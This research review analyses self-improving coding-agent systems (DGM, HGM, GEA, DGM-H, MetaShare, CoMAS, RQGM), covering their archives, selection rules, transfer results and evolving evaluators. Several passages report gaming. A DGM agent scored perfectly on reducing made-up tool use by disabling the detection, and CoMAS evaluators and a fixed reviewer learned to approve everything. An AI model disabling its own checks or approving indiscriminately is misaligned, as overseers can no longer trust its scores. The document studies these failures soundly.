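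Even that last third may not all be due to variety. If an agent gets a lucky score, DGM Greedy will keep returning to it until another agent beats that score, while the full DGM shifts to other agents as the lucky agent's children accumulate. Spreading attempts across agents therefore guards against misleading scores even when the agents in the archive are similar.

The comparisons also rest on few runs. Zhang and colleagues report repeated runs only for the full DGM on Polyglot, where three runs averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. DGM Greedy's 30.0% is well outside that range, which makes chance a less likely explanation for the Polyglot gap. But DGM Greedy's own variation is unknown, and a search that follows one agent at a time may well vary more. The SWE-bench comparison has no repeated runs. Branching from the best agent can also produce large gains. The agent in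 *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* roughly tripled its pass rate that way, though with a different setup.

In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) repeated the no-archive test outside coding, with five runs of each version. The paper has the same lead author as the DGM paper, and its system extends the DGM by letting the agent also rewrite the procedure for proposing changes. One task was to predict whether a conference had accepted a research paper. Another was to write a reward function, the scoring code used to train a simulated four-legged robot. The test measured how high the robot raised its body.

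| Version | Paper decisions, median (95% interval) | Robot reward, median (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| With archive | 0.710 (0.590–0.750) | 0.372 (0.355–0.436) |
| Without archive | 0.0 (0–0.560) | 0.116 (0–0.348) |

Both differences are statistically significant, so the archive's importance does not depend on one lucky run. The cause is still unclear, because the version without an archive again has to build on whatever it made last. An agent can also score zero on the paper task because it never learned to give its answer in the required format, which was the initial agent's problem.

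The robot experiment also produced a result that fits poorly with the archive view. The best way to gain height is to jump, and standing tall is a local optimum. The new system almost always found jumping. A version of the original DGM that the researchers had adapted to the task by hand often got stuck on standing, although it had an archive too. Its overall score was not significantly lower, so this is only an observation about typical behaviour, but keeping old agents was evidently not enough to escape that local optimum.

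The fixed-modifier comparison also tests whether the agents get better at improving themselves. The DGM's 11-point gap on SWE-bench suggests that they do. *SelfSearch* (2026) ran a similar test in a different system and found a much smaller effect on SWE-bench Verified, where keeping the initial agent as the only modifier lowered the score by 1.7 points with a GPT model and 2.9 with a DeepSeek model. The effect may be smaller because a better scaffold adds less to a stronger model. The DGM's 11-point gap also comes from single runs, so it should not serve as a general estimate.

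### Many agents are not the same as many kinds of agent

The parent-selection formula uses each agent's score and number of children, neither of which measures how different two agents are. Zhang and colleagues describe the principle as keeping a new design if it is "interestingly new", but their algorithm admits to the archive any child that can still edit code, even if it is almost identical to its parent.

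The DGM's selection formula can work against variety. Suppose an archive contains ten nearly identical agents and one with a very different design, and all eleven score 30% and have no children. The formula gives each agent the same weight, so the DGM draws one of the ten near-copies 91% of the time. Novelty search would favour the rare design because it rewards new behaviour.

Counting each agent's children does spread the search somewhat. It pushes the search away from agents that have already had many attempts, and different parents often lead to different children. How well this works depends on how varied the changes are, and those come from one model that proposes features and another that writes them. If the two models keep returning to the same few ideas, the archive fills up with versions of those ideas.

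Zhang and colleagues call the agents diverse, and the family tree of the SWE-bench run has many branches. But the branches show descent, and agents on distant branches can end up with the same tools. A direct test of diversity would compare the agents' code or the sets of tasks they solve. Other researchers could attempt this with the model logs that Zhang and colleagues have published. A more decisive experiment would run the DGM several times with its present rule and several times with one that also favours unusual agents.

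### Whether the improvements transfer

An agent that had narrowed to fit one benchmark and one model should lose its advantage on others. Zhang and colleagues checked this by testing the best agent from each run with other models and on the other benchmark.

| Search benchmark | Tested on | Initial agent | Best agent from the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | SWE-bench with o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
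| SWE-bench | SWE-bench with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| SWE-bench | Polyglot | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| Polyglot | Polyglot with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0% | 33.3% |
| Polyglot | Polyglot with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% |
| Polyglot | SWE-bench | 20.0% | 24.5% |

The agent from the SWE-bench run transfers well. It scores higher with Claude 3.7 Sonnet than with the model it evolved on, and on Polyglot it comes within two points of the agent that evolved on that benchmark. This is good evidence that changes such as a more precise editor are useful in general.

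The agent from the Polyglot run transfers poorly. It gains little more than a point with either Claude model, compared with 16.5 points with o3-mini. On SWE-bench it gains 4.5 points, whereas the search run on SWE-bench itself gained 30. Zhang and colleagues nevertheless conclude from the Polyglot results that the improvements generalise across models. A more natural reading is that this search mostly repaired weaknesses in how o3-mini worked with the initial scaffold. The initial agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet already scored 32.0%, more than the evolved agent achieved with o3-mini, so changing the model raised the score more than 80 iterations of search did.

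Transfer between programming languages was better. When the DGM searched using only Python exercises, the resulting agent was slightly better at Python and only somewhat worse at the other languages than an agent from a search that used all six.

Each of these tests compares an evolved agent with the initial one, so none isolates the effect of the archive. Agents from DGM Greedy might transfer just as well. The tests also cover only automatically marked programming tasks, so they can't show whether an evolved agent would be better at work without a clear score.

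### One objective

An archive changes which agents the DGM builds on, but the DGM still scores them on the same benchmark throughout the run. *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (2026) warns that repeatedly optimising against a fixed set of tasks may encourage adaptation to that benchmark, and it defines such systems to include those that keep earlier agents or reward novelty. The paper argues this without measuring it, but the drop from 38.0% to 30.7% on Polyglot is consistent with it. An archive also does not protect against a badly chosen score. When Zhang and colleagues had the DGM reduce made-up tool use, one agent earned a perfect score by disabling the detection.

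Zhang and colleagues also acknowledge that the exploration process stays fixed. The DGM can rewrite its tools and workflow, but it can't change how it selects parents or which agents it keeps. They left making that process modifiable for later work because of the computing it would require.

They also name the single objective as a limitation, and suggest letting the tasks evolve along with the agents, "as in true open-ended processes". New tasks could reward abilities that the original benchmark ignores, and a design that did poorly on the old tasks might do well on the new ones. But the present selection rule compares scores from different points in a run, and changing the tasks would make those scores hard to compare. An agent that solved 40% of the earlier tasks is not necessarily worse than one that solves 50% of the later ones, so the DGM would have to retest its archive or find another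 way to decide which agents to build on.

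## Later archive systems and what they changed

The DGM keeps every working agent, but it chooses which one to build on using only the agent's benchmark score and its number of working children. Among the researchers who extended it, some argued that an agent's own score poorly predicts how good its descendants will be. Others objected that a useful discovery stays in the branch where it was made, or that the DGM cannot change the step that proposes changes. They all kept the archive and changed how the search uses it.

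### Judging agents by their descendants

The Huxley-Gödel Machine (HGM) judges an agent by its clade, a biologist's term for an ancestor and all its descendants. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2025), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, start from an ideal measure, the expected score of the agent that the search would finally choose from a given clade. They prove that a system with perfect knowledge of this quantity could make the same decisions as Schmidhuber's Gödel machine. The proof assumes that only the final agent's score matters, that tests are repeatable, that searching for proofs is free and that every self-modification costs the same. In practice, HGM estimates the quantity from tests it has already run:

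CMP(a) ≈ passes in a's clade / (passes + failures in a's clade)

CMP stands for clade-metaproductivity. Suppose agents A and B have each attempted 60 tasks, and each has two children that have done the same.

| Agent | Own result | Each child's result | Own score | Clade score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 of 60 | 15 of 60 | 50% | 60/180 = 33% |
| B | 18 of 60 | 36 of 60 | 30% | 90/180 = 50% |

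Given these two agents, the DGM would pick A 81% of the time. HGM uses Thompson sampling, drawing a random number for each agent from a probability distribution centred near that agent's clade score and building on the agent with the highest draw. Each distribution narrows as tests accumulate. HGM would pick A less than 0.1% of the time.

In a full archive, HGM would more often build on one of B's children, which have no descendants yet, so their clade score is their own 60%. A weak agent without descendants likewise gets no credit for its potential, and it would be selected mainly because HGM has tested it only a few times. With 3 passes in 10 tests, it would draw a higher score than B about 11% of the time, but with the same pass rate over 60 tests, the chance falls well under 1%.

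HGM also changes the testing schedule. The DGM tests each new agent on a batch of tasks at once, whereas HGM decides after each test whether to run another or create a new agent. After 800 tests it will have created roughly 55 agents, compared with 13 if each agent were tested on 60 tasks. Agents that do well get more tests and so count for more in the clade score.

Wang and colleagues checked the measure on finished search trees by correlating the value that guides each system's search with the best score among an agent's descendants. They excluded the agent itself and the branch containing its best descendant from HGM's estimate, so that the estimate did not include the result it was meant to predict. The weighted figures count each agent in proportion to the number of tests behind its prediction. SICA is the agent from *A Self-Improving Coding Agent*, which always builds on the best version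 so far.

| Guide | SWE-bench, weighted | SWE-bench, unweighted | Polyglot, weighted | Polyglot, unweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own score (SICA) | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Own score (DGM) | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| Clade score (HGM) | 0.78 | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.87 |

The clade score always predicts better, but on SWE-bench most of its advantage disappears without the weighting. It also uses information that becomes available only after the search has built on an agent, whereas the agent's own score is available immediately. The correlations are therefore good evidence that a line's past predicts its future, but much weaker evidence that HGM can recognise a good ancestor early.

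With 800 tests each, HGM reached 56.7% on 60 SWE-bench tasks and the DGM reached 53.3%. On Polyglot, they reached 30.5% and 27.1%. Each lead amounts to about two tasks. HGM's reduction in CPU time is more impressive. It used 517 CPU-hours against the DGM's 1,231 on SWE-bench and 347 against 2,385 on Polyglot, though some of this reduction comes from running tests and modifications in parallel. In a longer HGM run on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, the pass rate rose from 53.2% to 61.4%. On unseen tasks from a related benchmark, the resulting agent scored 40.1%, compared with 34.8% for its ancestor and 39.6% for SWE-agent, a leading human-designed agent, with the same model.

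An outside group, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), got mixed results when they reran HGM with a newer model as a baseline for their own system in *Mendel Gödel Machine*. HGM raised the Polyglot score from 50.8% to 77.9%, but the agent it produced scored slightly lower than the initial agent on SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of repository tasks (13.3% against 16.7%). An agent from a search on SWE-bench carried over well to two other models.

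Nothing in HGM favours variety. It drops the DGM's penalty for having many children, so a successful lineage keeps attracting attempts. HGM's sampling also becomes less random as the budget runs out.

### Sharing between branches

In the DGM, agents in two branches might each develop a useful tool, but no agent gets both unless an agent in one branch reinvents the other's tool. Group-Evolving Agents (GEA) addresses this by modifying agents in groups. Weng, Antoniades and colleagues (2026) used groups of two.

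GEA also rewards novelty explicitly. It represents each agent by the list of test tasks it solves. The distance between two agents is 1 minus the cosine similarity of their lists, so it is 0 if they solve the same tasks and 1 if they have none in common. An agent's novelty, nov(i), is its average distance from the four agents most similar to it. GEA then ranks agents by

score(i) = α_i · √nov(i)

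where α_i is the agent's pass rate, and takes the top two as parents. An agent with a 60% pass rate and a novelty of 0.04 scores 0.12. One with 40% and a novelty of 0.16 scores 0.16, so GEA prefers it. If ten agents in the archive solve exactly the same tasks, each has a novelty of zero and ranks last, however good it is. The DGM would have kept drawing from those ten.

The measure compares only which tasks agents solve, so two very different designs that solve the same tasks count as identical. It can also make an agent look novel when it is only weaker. If one agent solves 16 tasks and another solves only 4 of those 16, their distance is 0.5, which is large, even though the second agent solves no task that the first does not.

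Each parent then adds its past code changes to a shared pool, along with its attempt at a task it failed, the log of that attempt and the test result. A separate model reads the pool and writes suggestions for each parent, which each parent uses to edit its own code. The two children enter the archive if they still work.

Weng and colleagues compared GEA with a DGM-style system that produced the same number of agents using the same models. GEA scored 71.0% on SWE-bench Verified against 56.7%, and 88.3% on Polyglot against 68.3%. The two SWE-bench scores may come from different sets of tasks. If each is one agent's pass rate, 71.0% matches 355 of 500 tasks but is impossible with 60 tasks, while 56.7% matches 34 of 60 but is impossible with 500. A score on 60 tasks has a standard error of about six points, so the true gap could be much smaller or larger than 14 points.

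The history of individual tools is more direct evidence of sharing. Of nine tool features that drove improvement, GEA's best agent had eight and the baseline's best had five. The baseline had discovered the other four, but in branches that did not lead to its best agent. Weng and colleagues also planted bugs in agents' code, which GEA repaired in 1.4 iterations on average and the baseline in 5. However, GEA's faulty agent worked alongside a bug-free one from its original parent group, so it could consult something close to a correct version.

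These comparisons cannot separate the effect of the novelty term from that of sharing, because GEA has both and the baseline has neither. Sharing can also make agents more alike. The three best agents on SWE-bench all contain the same three changes, which together account for 42 percentage points of improvement in the paper's breakdown. Weng and colleagues expect the archive's diversity to keep growing, but adding agents would not guarantee this.

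Liu and colleagues tested sharing between lines of agents separately. Their system, which extends HGM, sometimes shows a failing agent how an agent from another line handled the same task. It can also show an agent its own attempts at two different tasks. The full system scored 93.2% on the Polyglot subset. It scored 74.6% without the comparison between lines and 79.7% without the comparison between tasks. HGM, which has neither, scored 77.9%. The comparison between lines appears to matter a great deal, but removing it should not have lowered the score below HGM's, because that version still had the comparison between tasks. Chance probably moves these scores by several points, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they could do few repeated runs.

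### Editing the procedure that makes the changes

The DGM proposes changes using a prompt that its designers wrote for coding. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang and colleagues point out that a system that gets better at writing poetry would not necessarily get better at editing its own code. Outside coding, the procedure for making changes has to improve separately.

DGM-Hyperagents (DGM-H) joins two agents in one editable program. The task agent does the task, and the meta agent reads earlier agents and their results, then edits the program, including its own code. Each child inherits both agents. At the start, the meta agent's only instruction is to modify any part of the codebase. It cannot change the tasks, the scoring, the underlying model or, in the main experiments, how parents are chosen.

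| Domain | Task | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | Solve Polyglot exercises | Share solved |
| Paper review | Predict whether a conference accepted a paper | Share of correct predictions |
| Robotics | Write a reward function for training a four-legged robot | How well the trained robot walks, or in the final test how high it raises its body |
| Mathematics grading | Grade solutions to Olympiad problems | Share of grades that match an expert's |

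Paper review and grading call for judgement, but here both have an answer key, so DGM-H still optimises fixed scores.

On coding, DGM-H nearly matched the original DGM, rising from 14% to 34% on the 50 tasks that guided the search and from 8.4% to 26.7% on the full benchmark. On paper review and robotics, the other two domains that DGM-H optimised, the original DGM had a median score of zero. A version of the original that the researchers adapted by hand scored 0.590 and 0.348, against 0.710 and 0.372 for DGM-H. These differences are not statistically significant, so the main gain is that DGM-H did not need to be adapted by hand. When the initial meta agent made every change, the scores fell to 0.0 and 0.213, both significantly lower than DGM-H's.

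Zhang and colleagues then tested whether the improved procedure works in a new domain. They took agents from the paper-review and robotics runs, froze their meta agents, and gave them 50 iterations to produce a mathematics grader. They measured the gain in test accuracy over the starting task agent.

| Carried over from earlier runs | Median gain (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.0 (0–0.130) |
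| Task agent only | 0.100 (0–0.560) |
| Meta agent only | 0.620 (0.550–0.660) |
| Both | 0.630 (0.540–0.630) |

Nearly all the benefit comes from the meta agent. The transferred programs include a record of scores across generations and a memory file with notes on what had worked and why, both useful for almost any task. The starting agents scored about zero, partly because they did not give answers in the required format, so some of the 0.63 gain comes from learning the format. The advantage also shrinks with time. When the meta agents could keep changing, DGM-H reached 0.640 after 200 iterations with the transfer and 0.610 without it, a difference that is not significant. Transfer seems to speed up the search more than it raises the score the search can reach.

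The rule for choosing parents is the same as the DGM's, except that the midpoint of the S-shaped curve is the average of the three best scores instead of a fixed 50%. If the leaders score 80% and another agent scores 50%, this change makes a leader more than 10 times as likely to be chosen as the other agent, up from about twice as likely, before adjusting for how many children each has. The search therefore concentrates more on its leaders as scores rise.

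In a side experiment, Zhang and colleagues let DGM-H rewrite this rule, starting from random choice. In every run, the system soon produced a version of the same textbook formula, which adds a bonus for agents with few children. Some later versions also added a bonus for diversity. Averaged over paper review and robotics, the results were 0.428 for random choice, 0.491 for the editable rule and 0.532 for the handwritten one. The differences are not significant, and there is no sign that the system can yet design a better search than its designers did.

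DGM-H also detected one kind of narrowing without instructions to look for it. In one case, the reviewing agent had come to accept 99% of papers and was right only 49% of the time. The meta agent had written code to track the spread of answers, and accuracy rose to 63% after a correction. The problem showed up in the score because always giving the same answer predicts decisions poorly, but a narrowing that left accuracy unchanged would not show up.

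### Passing on failures

When a change lowers the score, the archive keeps only a weak agent and some logs, so another branch may well try the same change. *MetaShare* (Bhutani, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) extends DGM-H by adding a short record of each result. A language model describes the change in general terms, such as adding a retry when output is malformed, and the system stores the description with the rise or fall in score. Before the next change, the meta agent sees up to five of the most successful records from other parents and up to five of the worst failures.

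MetaShare also promotes variety among the changes. It sorts them into six categories, including prompts, tools and memory, and favors showing successes from different categories. Every ten generations, another model audits the search. It receives the changes and their effects but not the task, and identifies neglected categories. Three copies of the meta agent propose changes in parallel, and fixed checks, such as whether the code compiles, determine which change goes forward.

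Bhutani and colleagues added these features one at a time on paper review, with five runs of each version.

| Version | Validation accuracy | Generations to best agent |
|---|---|---|
| Successes only, one proposal | 0.69 | 63 |
| Failures added | 0.73 | 60 |
| Three parallel proposals added | 0.78 | 48 |
| Auditor added (full system) | 0.83 | 36 |
| Three proposals, no shared records or auditor | 0.72 | 55 |

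Passing on records of failures adds four points, or two on the training tasks. The content of the records appears to matter as well as the extra text. On Polyglot, replacing them with shuffled records of the same length lowered accuracy from 0.45 to 0.38. That comparison is harder to interpret because the full system switched its task agent to a different model partway through, at the auditor's suggestion. When Bhutani and colleagues kept the original model throughout, accuracy was 0.34 with the auditor and 0.30 without.

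MetaShare scored 0.79 on the paper-review test set, compared with the 0.71 Zhang and colleagues published for DGM-H. It used fewer tokens than DGM-H on paper review but 2.4 times as many on mathematics grading.

The failure records can work against the purpose of the archive. MetaShare labels any change that doesn't raise the score as a failure, but a stepping stone to a better agent often brings no improvement at first. The weaker agent stays in the archive, but agents in other branches may receive a warning against the idea behind it. Bhutani and colleagues see a related danger that changes that make an agent more cautious could lower its score and end up on the list of things to avoid.

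### Variety in the search, one winner at the end

| System | Treatment of diversity | Basis of the final choice |
|---|---|---|
| HGM | Neither measured nor rewarded | Cautious estimate of the agent's own pass rate |
| GEA | Measured by tasks solved and rewarded when choosing parents | Pass rate |
| DGM-H | Hoped for, through the archive and the penalty for many children | Validation or training score, averaged across domains |
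| MetaShare | Measured by category of change and encouraged in proposals | Validation score, or development score on Polyglot |

The records of what happened to each agent may be more useful than the archived agents themselves. HGM uses the results of an agent's descendants, GEA uses logs and code changes, DGM-H uses notes about earlier attempts, and MetaShare uses failures. Each system beat its baseline in most of its developers' own tests, although DGM-H ended slightly below the original DGM on coding. Much of the improvement could come from better information rather than greater variety.

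The cleanest estimate of what deliberate variety adds comes from MetaShare, where Bhutani and colleagues removed the auditor and left the other parts in place. Removing it lowered scores by about five points on paper review and four on Polyglot with the model held constant. This supports the archive view's claim that variety helps a search reach a higher score. However, the auditor adds variety to the kinds of change that agents try, and these experiments did not test whether the resulting agents differed more from one another.

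All four systems maintain variety only to reach a better score, and each finally selects a single agent by that score. A user who wanted several good but different agents would have to choose them from the archive, and none of the four papers evaluates its archive as a collection. Despite better use of the archive, improvement in DGM-H still levels off within a few hundred iterations, Zhang and colleagues report. They suspect that the fixed tasks and scoring may be responsible.

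## The view that agents can supply and revise the reward themselves

Every system so far needs an outside source of scores, such as tests or an answer key, before it can start, and many tasks have neither. People often improve without one by discussing and criticising each other's work. Xue and colleagues built CoMAS to test whether language models can do the same. It trains agents on an interaction reward, a signal computed from what agents say about each other's work.

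Other researchers also revise the judges. As agents improve, their mistakes become harder to spot, so a judge that was good enough at the start may eventually approve almost everything.

### From a discussion to a reward

CoMAS gives its agents questions but never the answers. In the main experiments, four agents discuss each question for eight rounds, and each round has three steps:

1. **Solution.** An agent reads the question and the last two rounds of discussion, then writes a solution.
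2. **Evaluation.** An agent looks for flaws in the solution. Its prompt asks for every possible error, because language models tend to agree with what they read.
3. **Scoring.** An agent reads the solution and the criticism and gives a score from 1 to 3.

CoMAS picks the agent for each step at random, so one agent can fill several roles. With four agents, the three roles go to three different agents only 37.5% of the time.

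If the score is τ, the solver's reward is (τ − 1)/2 and the evaluator's is 1 minus that.

| Score | Meaning | Solver's reward | Evaluator's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | The solution is correct and the criticism is unfounded | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | The criticism identifies only minor flaws | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | The criticism identifies a fatal mistake | 0 | 1 |

The solver and evaluator thus play a zero-sum game, in which one gains what the other loses. The solver is rewarded for leaving nothing to criticise, while the evaluator is rewarded for finding serious faults. But when a solution is correct, the evaluator gets no reward for saying so and can gain only by convincing the scorer of a fault that isn't there.

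The design therefore depends on the scorer, but nothing in the reward encourages accurate scoring. The scorer gets 0 for any score in the right format and −1 otherwise. In a sample discussion from Xue and colleagues, the agents calculate the length of a copper wire, which is about 5,000 cm. A solution of 5,000 cm received a score of 2, while a later, less accurate solution of 4,840 cm received a 3 and earned twice the reward.

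### How the reward changes the model

Each agent learns from its own outputs in all three roles, through a reinforcement-learning algorithm called REINFORCE++. For each token (a word or part of a word) in an output o, the algorithm computes an advantage:

A_t = r(o) − β · Σ log(π(o_λ) / π_ref(o_λ)), summed over λ from t to the end of the output

Here r(o) is the reward for the whole output, π is the probability the current model assigns to a token, and π_ref is the probability the starting model assigns to it. The sum penalizes drift from the starting model, and β sets the weight of this penalty. If training has doubled a token's probability, that token adds log 2, or about 0.69, to the sum.

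The algorithm then subtracts the batch's average advantage from each token's advantage and divides the result by the standard deviation. The update makes tokens with above-average advantages more probable and the others less probable. Clipping limits each step. If a token with a positive advantage had a probability of 0.10 before the update, raising it above 0.12 does not improve the objective any further.

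Xue and colleagues set β to 0 in their experiments, which switched off the drift penalty. Clipping limits how far an agent moves in one update, but many small updates in the same direction can still take it far from the starting model.

### What training achieved

The four agents began as copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open model. They trained on 2,000 questions (600 in mathematics, 600 in programming and 800 in science). Xue and colleagues then tested them on seven benchmarks in four setups. In two setups, an agent answered alone, either once or by self-consistency (a vote among several answers). In the other two, agents debated their answers or conversed in the style of AutoGen, a multi-agent framework.

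| Setup | Average before training | Average after training | Range of gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 54.2 | 55.7 | 0.67 to 2.20 |
| Self-consistency | 56.9 | 58.9 | 0.80 to 3.66 |
| Debate | 56.5 | 58.3 | 0.40 to 6.10 |
| AutoGen | 33.5 | 43.3 | 2.61 to 19.80 |

Scores rose on every benchmark in every setup. The single-agent gains are small, but they held up when Xue and colleagues repeated those tests with five random seeds. CoMAS also did slightly better on average than MAPoRL, which in this comparison learned from a program that checks answers. A single agent gained 1.5 points from CoMAS and 1.05 from MAPoRL. This comparison is the paper's best evidence that agents can do without an answer key, although it comes from one training run of each method.

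The largest gain came mostly from fixing a setup that worked badly for this model. Training raised the AutoGen score on the mathematics benchmark GSM8K from 52.6 to 72.4, but a single trained agent answering directly scored 85.4. The trained AutoGen group also scored below one untrained agent on all seven benchmarks. With a 7-billion-parameter model, which worked well with AutoGen before training, the average AutoGen gain was 1.6 points.

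The AutoGen gain also does not depend much on having several agents. Xue and colleagues trained a single agent that solved, criticised and scored its own work. It reached 73.4 on GSM8K under AutoGen, slightly more than an agent from the group of four. Its average AutoGen gain across the benchmarks was about four fifths of the group's.

In the other setups, the single agent gained almost nothing or got slightly worse, and Xue and colleagues conclude that CoMAS improves as agents are added. But the four-agent run produced 16 times as many training samples as the single-agent run, or four times as many per agent. The extra training could explain some of the difference. A fairer test would give the single agent as many samples as each member of the group received.

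### What happens when a step is missing

Xue and colleagues trained two simpler versions to test whether the adversarial reward was necessary. One has no evaluation step, so the scorer judges each solution without any criticism to draw on. The other has no scoring step. Instead, evaluators label each solution correct or incorrect, the solver's reward is the share of "correct" labels, and evaluators earn rewards for agreeing with one another.

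| Version | Single agent | Self-consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 54.2 | 56.9 |
| CoMAS, four agents | 55.7 | 58.9 |
| CoMAS, two agents | 54.5 | 57.8 |
| Without evaluation | 53.4 | 56.2 |
| Without scoring | 54.1 | 56.6 |

Both simpler versions ended below the untrained model, though the one without scoring was only just below it. Xue and colleagues say they used two agents in their ablations, but they compare the simpler versions with the four-agent results. The full design's advantage is about half as large when its two-agent version is used instead, which is probably the fairer comparison.

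The two versions failed in opposite ways. Without evaluation, average rewards started near 0.8 and fell as the agents became harsher judges. Without scoring, rewards rose towards 1 because the evaluators learned to approve everything. In one example, the agents had to find the voltage across a copper strip in a magnetic field. The solution gave 0.95 volts, but the true value is about 16 millionths of a volt. One evaluator first said there was a calculation error, then repeated the same calculation and labelled the answer correct.

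This is a clear case of metric convergence. The system rewarded agreement, and the agents settled on universal approval because it is the easiest way to agree. An interaction reward can fail just as a fixed score can, and this one failed within a short training run.

### How well the rewards match the truth

In the full version of CoMAS, average rewards stay near 0.5 throughout training, which Xue and colleagues take as a sign of stability. But the solver's and evaluator's rewards always add up to 1, so their average is 0.5 whatever the agents do. If scorers approved every solution, solvers would get 1 and evaluators 0, and the average would still be 0.5. An individual agent's average can move a little, because agents don't fill the roles equally often, but the curve could still look stable during such a collapse.

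Xue and colleagues ran a more useful check by comparing the rewards with the true answers. They turned each reward into a verdict of correct or incorrect and measured how often the verdicts were right.

| | Start of training | Step 10 | Step 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the agents' answers | 38.4% | 42.1% | 45.8% |
| Share of approved solutions that were correct | 39.5% | 46.3% | 50.1% |
| Share of correct solutions that won approval | 20.3% | 38.1% | 29.0% |

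They conclude that the agents improved because the rewards became more accurate, not because of reward hacking. The benchmark gains show that the agents learned something real, but the reward seems to have been only slightly better than chance at picking out correct solutions. If scorers had approved solutions at random, approved solutions would have been correct as often as solutions overall. Instead, they were correct more often by about one percentage point at the start and about four at step 30. This comparison is rough, since the accuracy figures come from a validation set and the verdicts may cover other questions. After step 10, the reward also missed a growing share of correct solutions.

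Xue and colleagues also say that CoMAS suits open-ended problems whose solutions are hard to verify, but they trained and tested it only on questions with checkable answers, though the agents never saw those answers in training. The scoring scale assumes that a solution is either right or contains mistakes, which doesn't fit a research proposal or a story very well. They also did not measure whether training made the agents' answers more alike.

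### Mixing two models

Copies of one model are likely to share blind spots, so the evaluator and the scorer may miss the solver's mistakes. Xue and colleagues tested a more varied group by pairing Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with Meta's Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct.

| Setup | Average gain, two copies of Qwen | Average gain, Qwen and Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 0.3 | 2.2 |
| Self-consistency | 0.9 | 2.8 |
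| Debate | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| AutoGen | 9.7 | 6.6 |

Outside AutoGen, the mixed pair gained more than two or even four copies of Qwen did. This is the most direct support in the CoMAS experiments for the idea that variety among agents helps them learn. But it rests on a single pairing, so the benefit could be due to something particular to Llama, such as stricter judging, rather than to the difference between the models. Testing a pair of Llama agents would help separate these explanations.

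### Replacing the judge during the search

CoMAS uses the same weights to produce solutions and scores, so its judges change only as a by-product. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) instead describes a system, RQGM, in which the search also improves the evaluator. RQGM is named after the biologist Leigh Van Valen's Red Queen hypothesis, that species have to keep evolving because their competitors do.

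RQGM extends the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which judges an agent by its descendants, and adds the editable meta agent from *Hyperagents*. Each entry in its archive contains a task agent, an evaluator and a meta agent that can rewrite all three. In one experiment, the task agent writes scientific papers and the evaluator reviews them.

The search runs in stages called epochs. Within an epoch, one frozen evaluator scores every task agent, so the target does not move. Meanwhile, the meta agents produce new evaluators. At the end of the epoch, RQGM decides whether to replace the current one:

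1. The candidates judge examples from an anchor, a fixed set of cases whose correct verdicts come from outside the system. For paper reviewers, the anchor consists of real papers and the decisions to accept or reject them.
2. RQGM gives each candidate a cautious estimate of its accuracy and picks the highest. In a tie, the current evaluator stays.
3. If a new evaluator wins, RQGM deletes every score that depended on the old one. It keeps the agents themselves and scores them again when the search returns to them.

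For an evaluator with s correct verdicts and f wrong ones, the cautious estimate is the 5th percentile of a Beta(1 + s, 1 + f) distribution, which describes the likely values of the evaluator's true accuracy. An evaluator with 8 correct verdicts out of 10 gets about 0.53, while one with 70 out of 100 gets about 0.62. RQGM would choose the second because its record is much less likely to be luck.

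Iacob and colleagues prove a simple bound on how much a replacement can hurt. If every estimate is within η of the evaluator's true accuracy Q on the anchor, then

Q(new) ≥ Q(old) − 2η

If the estimates are exact, a replacement never lowers accuracy on the anchor. The bound does not cover accuracy on the agents' own work, which may differ considerably from the anchor's examples.

Deleting old scores requires a lot of re-scoring, so RQGM considers replacements only after 1, 2, 4, 8 evaluations and so on, which keeps the total re-scoring below twice the search budget. When Iacob and colleagues kept the old scores as a test, the ranking of agents hardly changed after a replacement, and replacements eventually stopped.

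### What RQGM achieved

Iacob and colleagues compared RQGM with a version of the same search that keeps its evaluators fixed.

| Task | Measure | Fixed evaluator | RQGM |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE (long software tasks) | Share of 28 tasks solved | 75.0% | 82.1% |
| Polyglot | Share of 166 tasks solved | 69.9% | 71.7% |
| Paper writing | Acceptance by four model reviewers | 21.8% | 40.5% |
| Proof writing | Average grade out of 7 from three model graders | 3.73 | 4.33 |

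The coding leads were two tasks on DeepSWE and three on Polyglot. There is also reason to doubt that the evolving reviewer caused the DeepSWE lead. The best coder appeared after only three of the run's eleven reviewer replacements. Every reviewer before the last accepted over 80% of the patches that failed the tests, and Iacob and colleagues acknowledge that such verdicts give the search almost no signal. Developing a reviewer may have helped in another way, since 83% of the accepted code changes affected code that the reviewer and the coder shared.

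Paper writing is the more relevant test, because no program can check a paper's quality. The best RQGM writer came from a search about five times as long as the baseline's, but another RQGM writer had a 38.8% acceptance rate at nearly the same cost as the baseline. The advantage also holds without the panel's RQGM reviewer, with acceptance rates of 43.7% for the best RQGM writer and 25.7% for the baseline.

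The meaning of acceptance is less certain. The four reviewers accepted between 5% and 86% of the best writer's papers, so acceptance depended more on the reviewer than on the writer. The writers also worked from the titles and abstracts of existing papers, and no human experts read what they wrote. Acceptance therefore measures how convincing the text was to other models, not whether anyone had done good research.

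The gains in proof writing are smaller. When Iacob and colleagues left out the grader that had evolved alongside the prover, the best RQGM prover scored 4.03, compared with 3.60 for the fixed-evaluator version and 4.08 for a hand-designed system. The hand-designed system also produced more proofs with full marks.

### Why a fixed judge fails

The best argument for replacing the judge comes from an ablation in which Iacob and colleagues kept one model reviewer throughout a search for better paper writers. By the end, the reviewer accepted all 75 validation papers, so its score could no longer distinguish a better writer from a worse one. Half of the real papers in the anchor had been rejected, and this reviewer judged only 78% of the anchor correctly. Replacing the reviewer during the search raised accuracy on the anchor above 90%.

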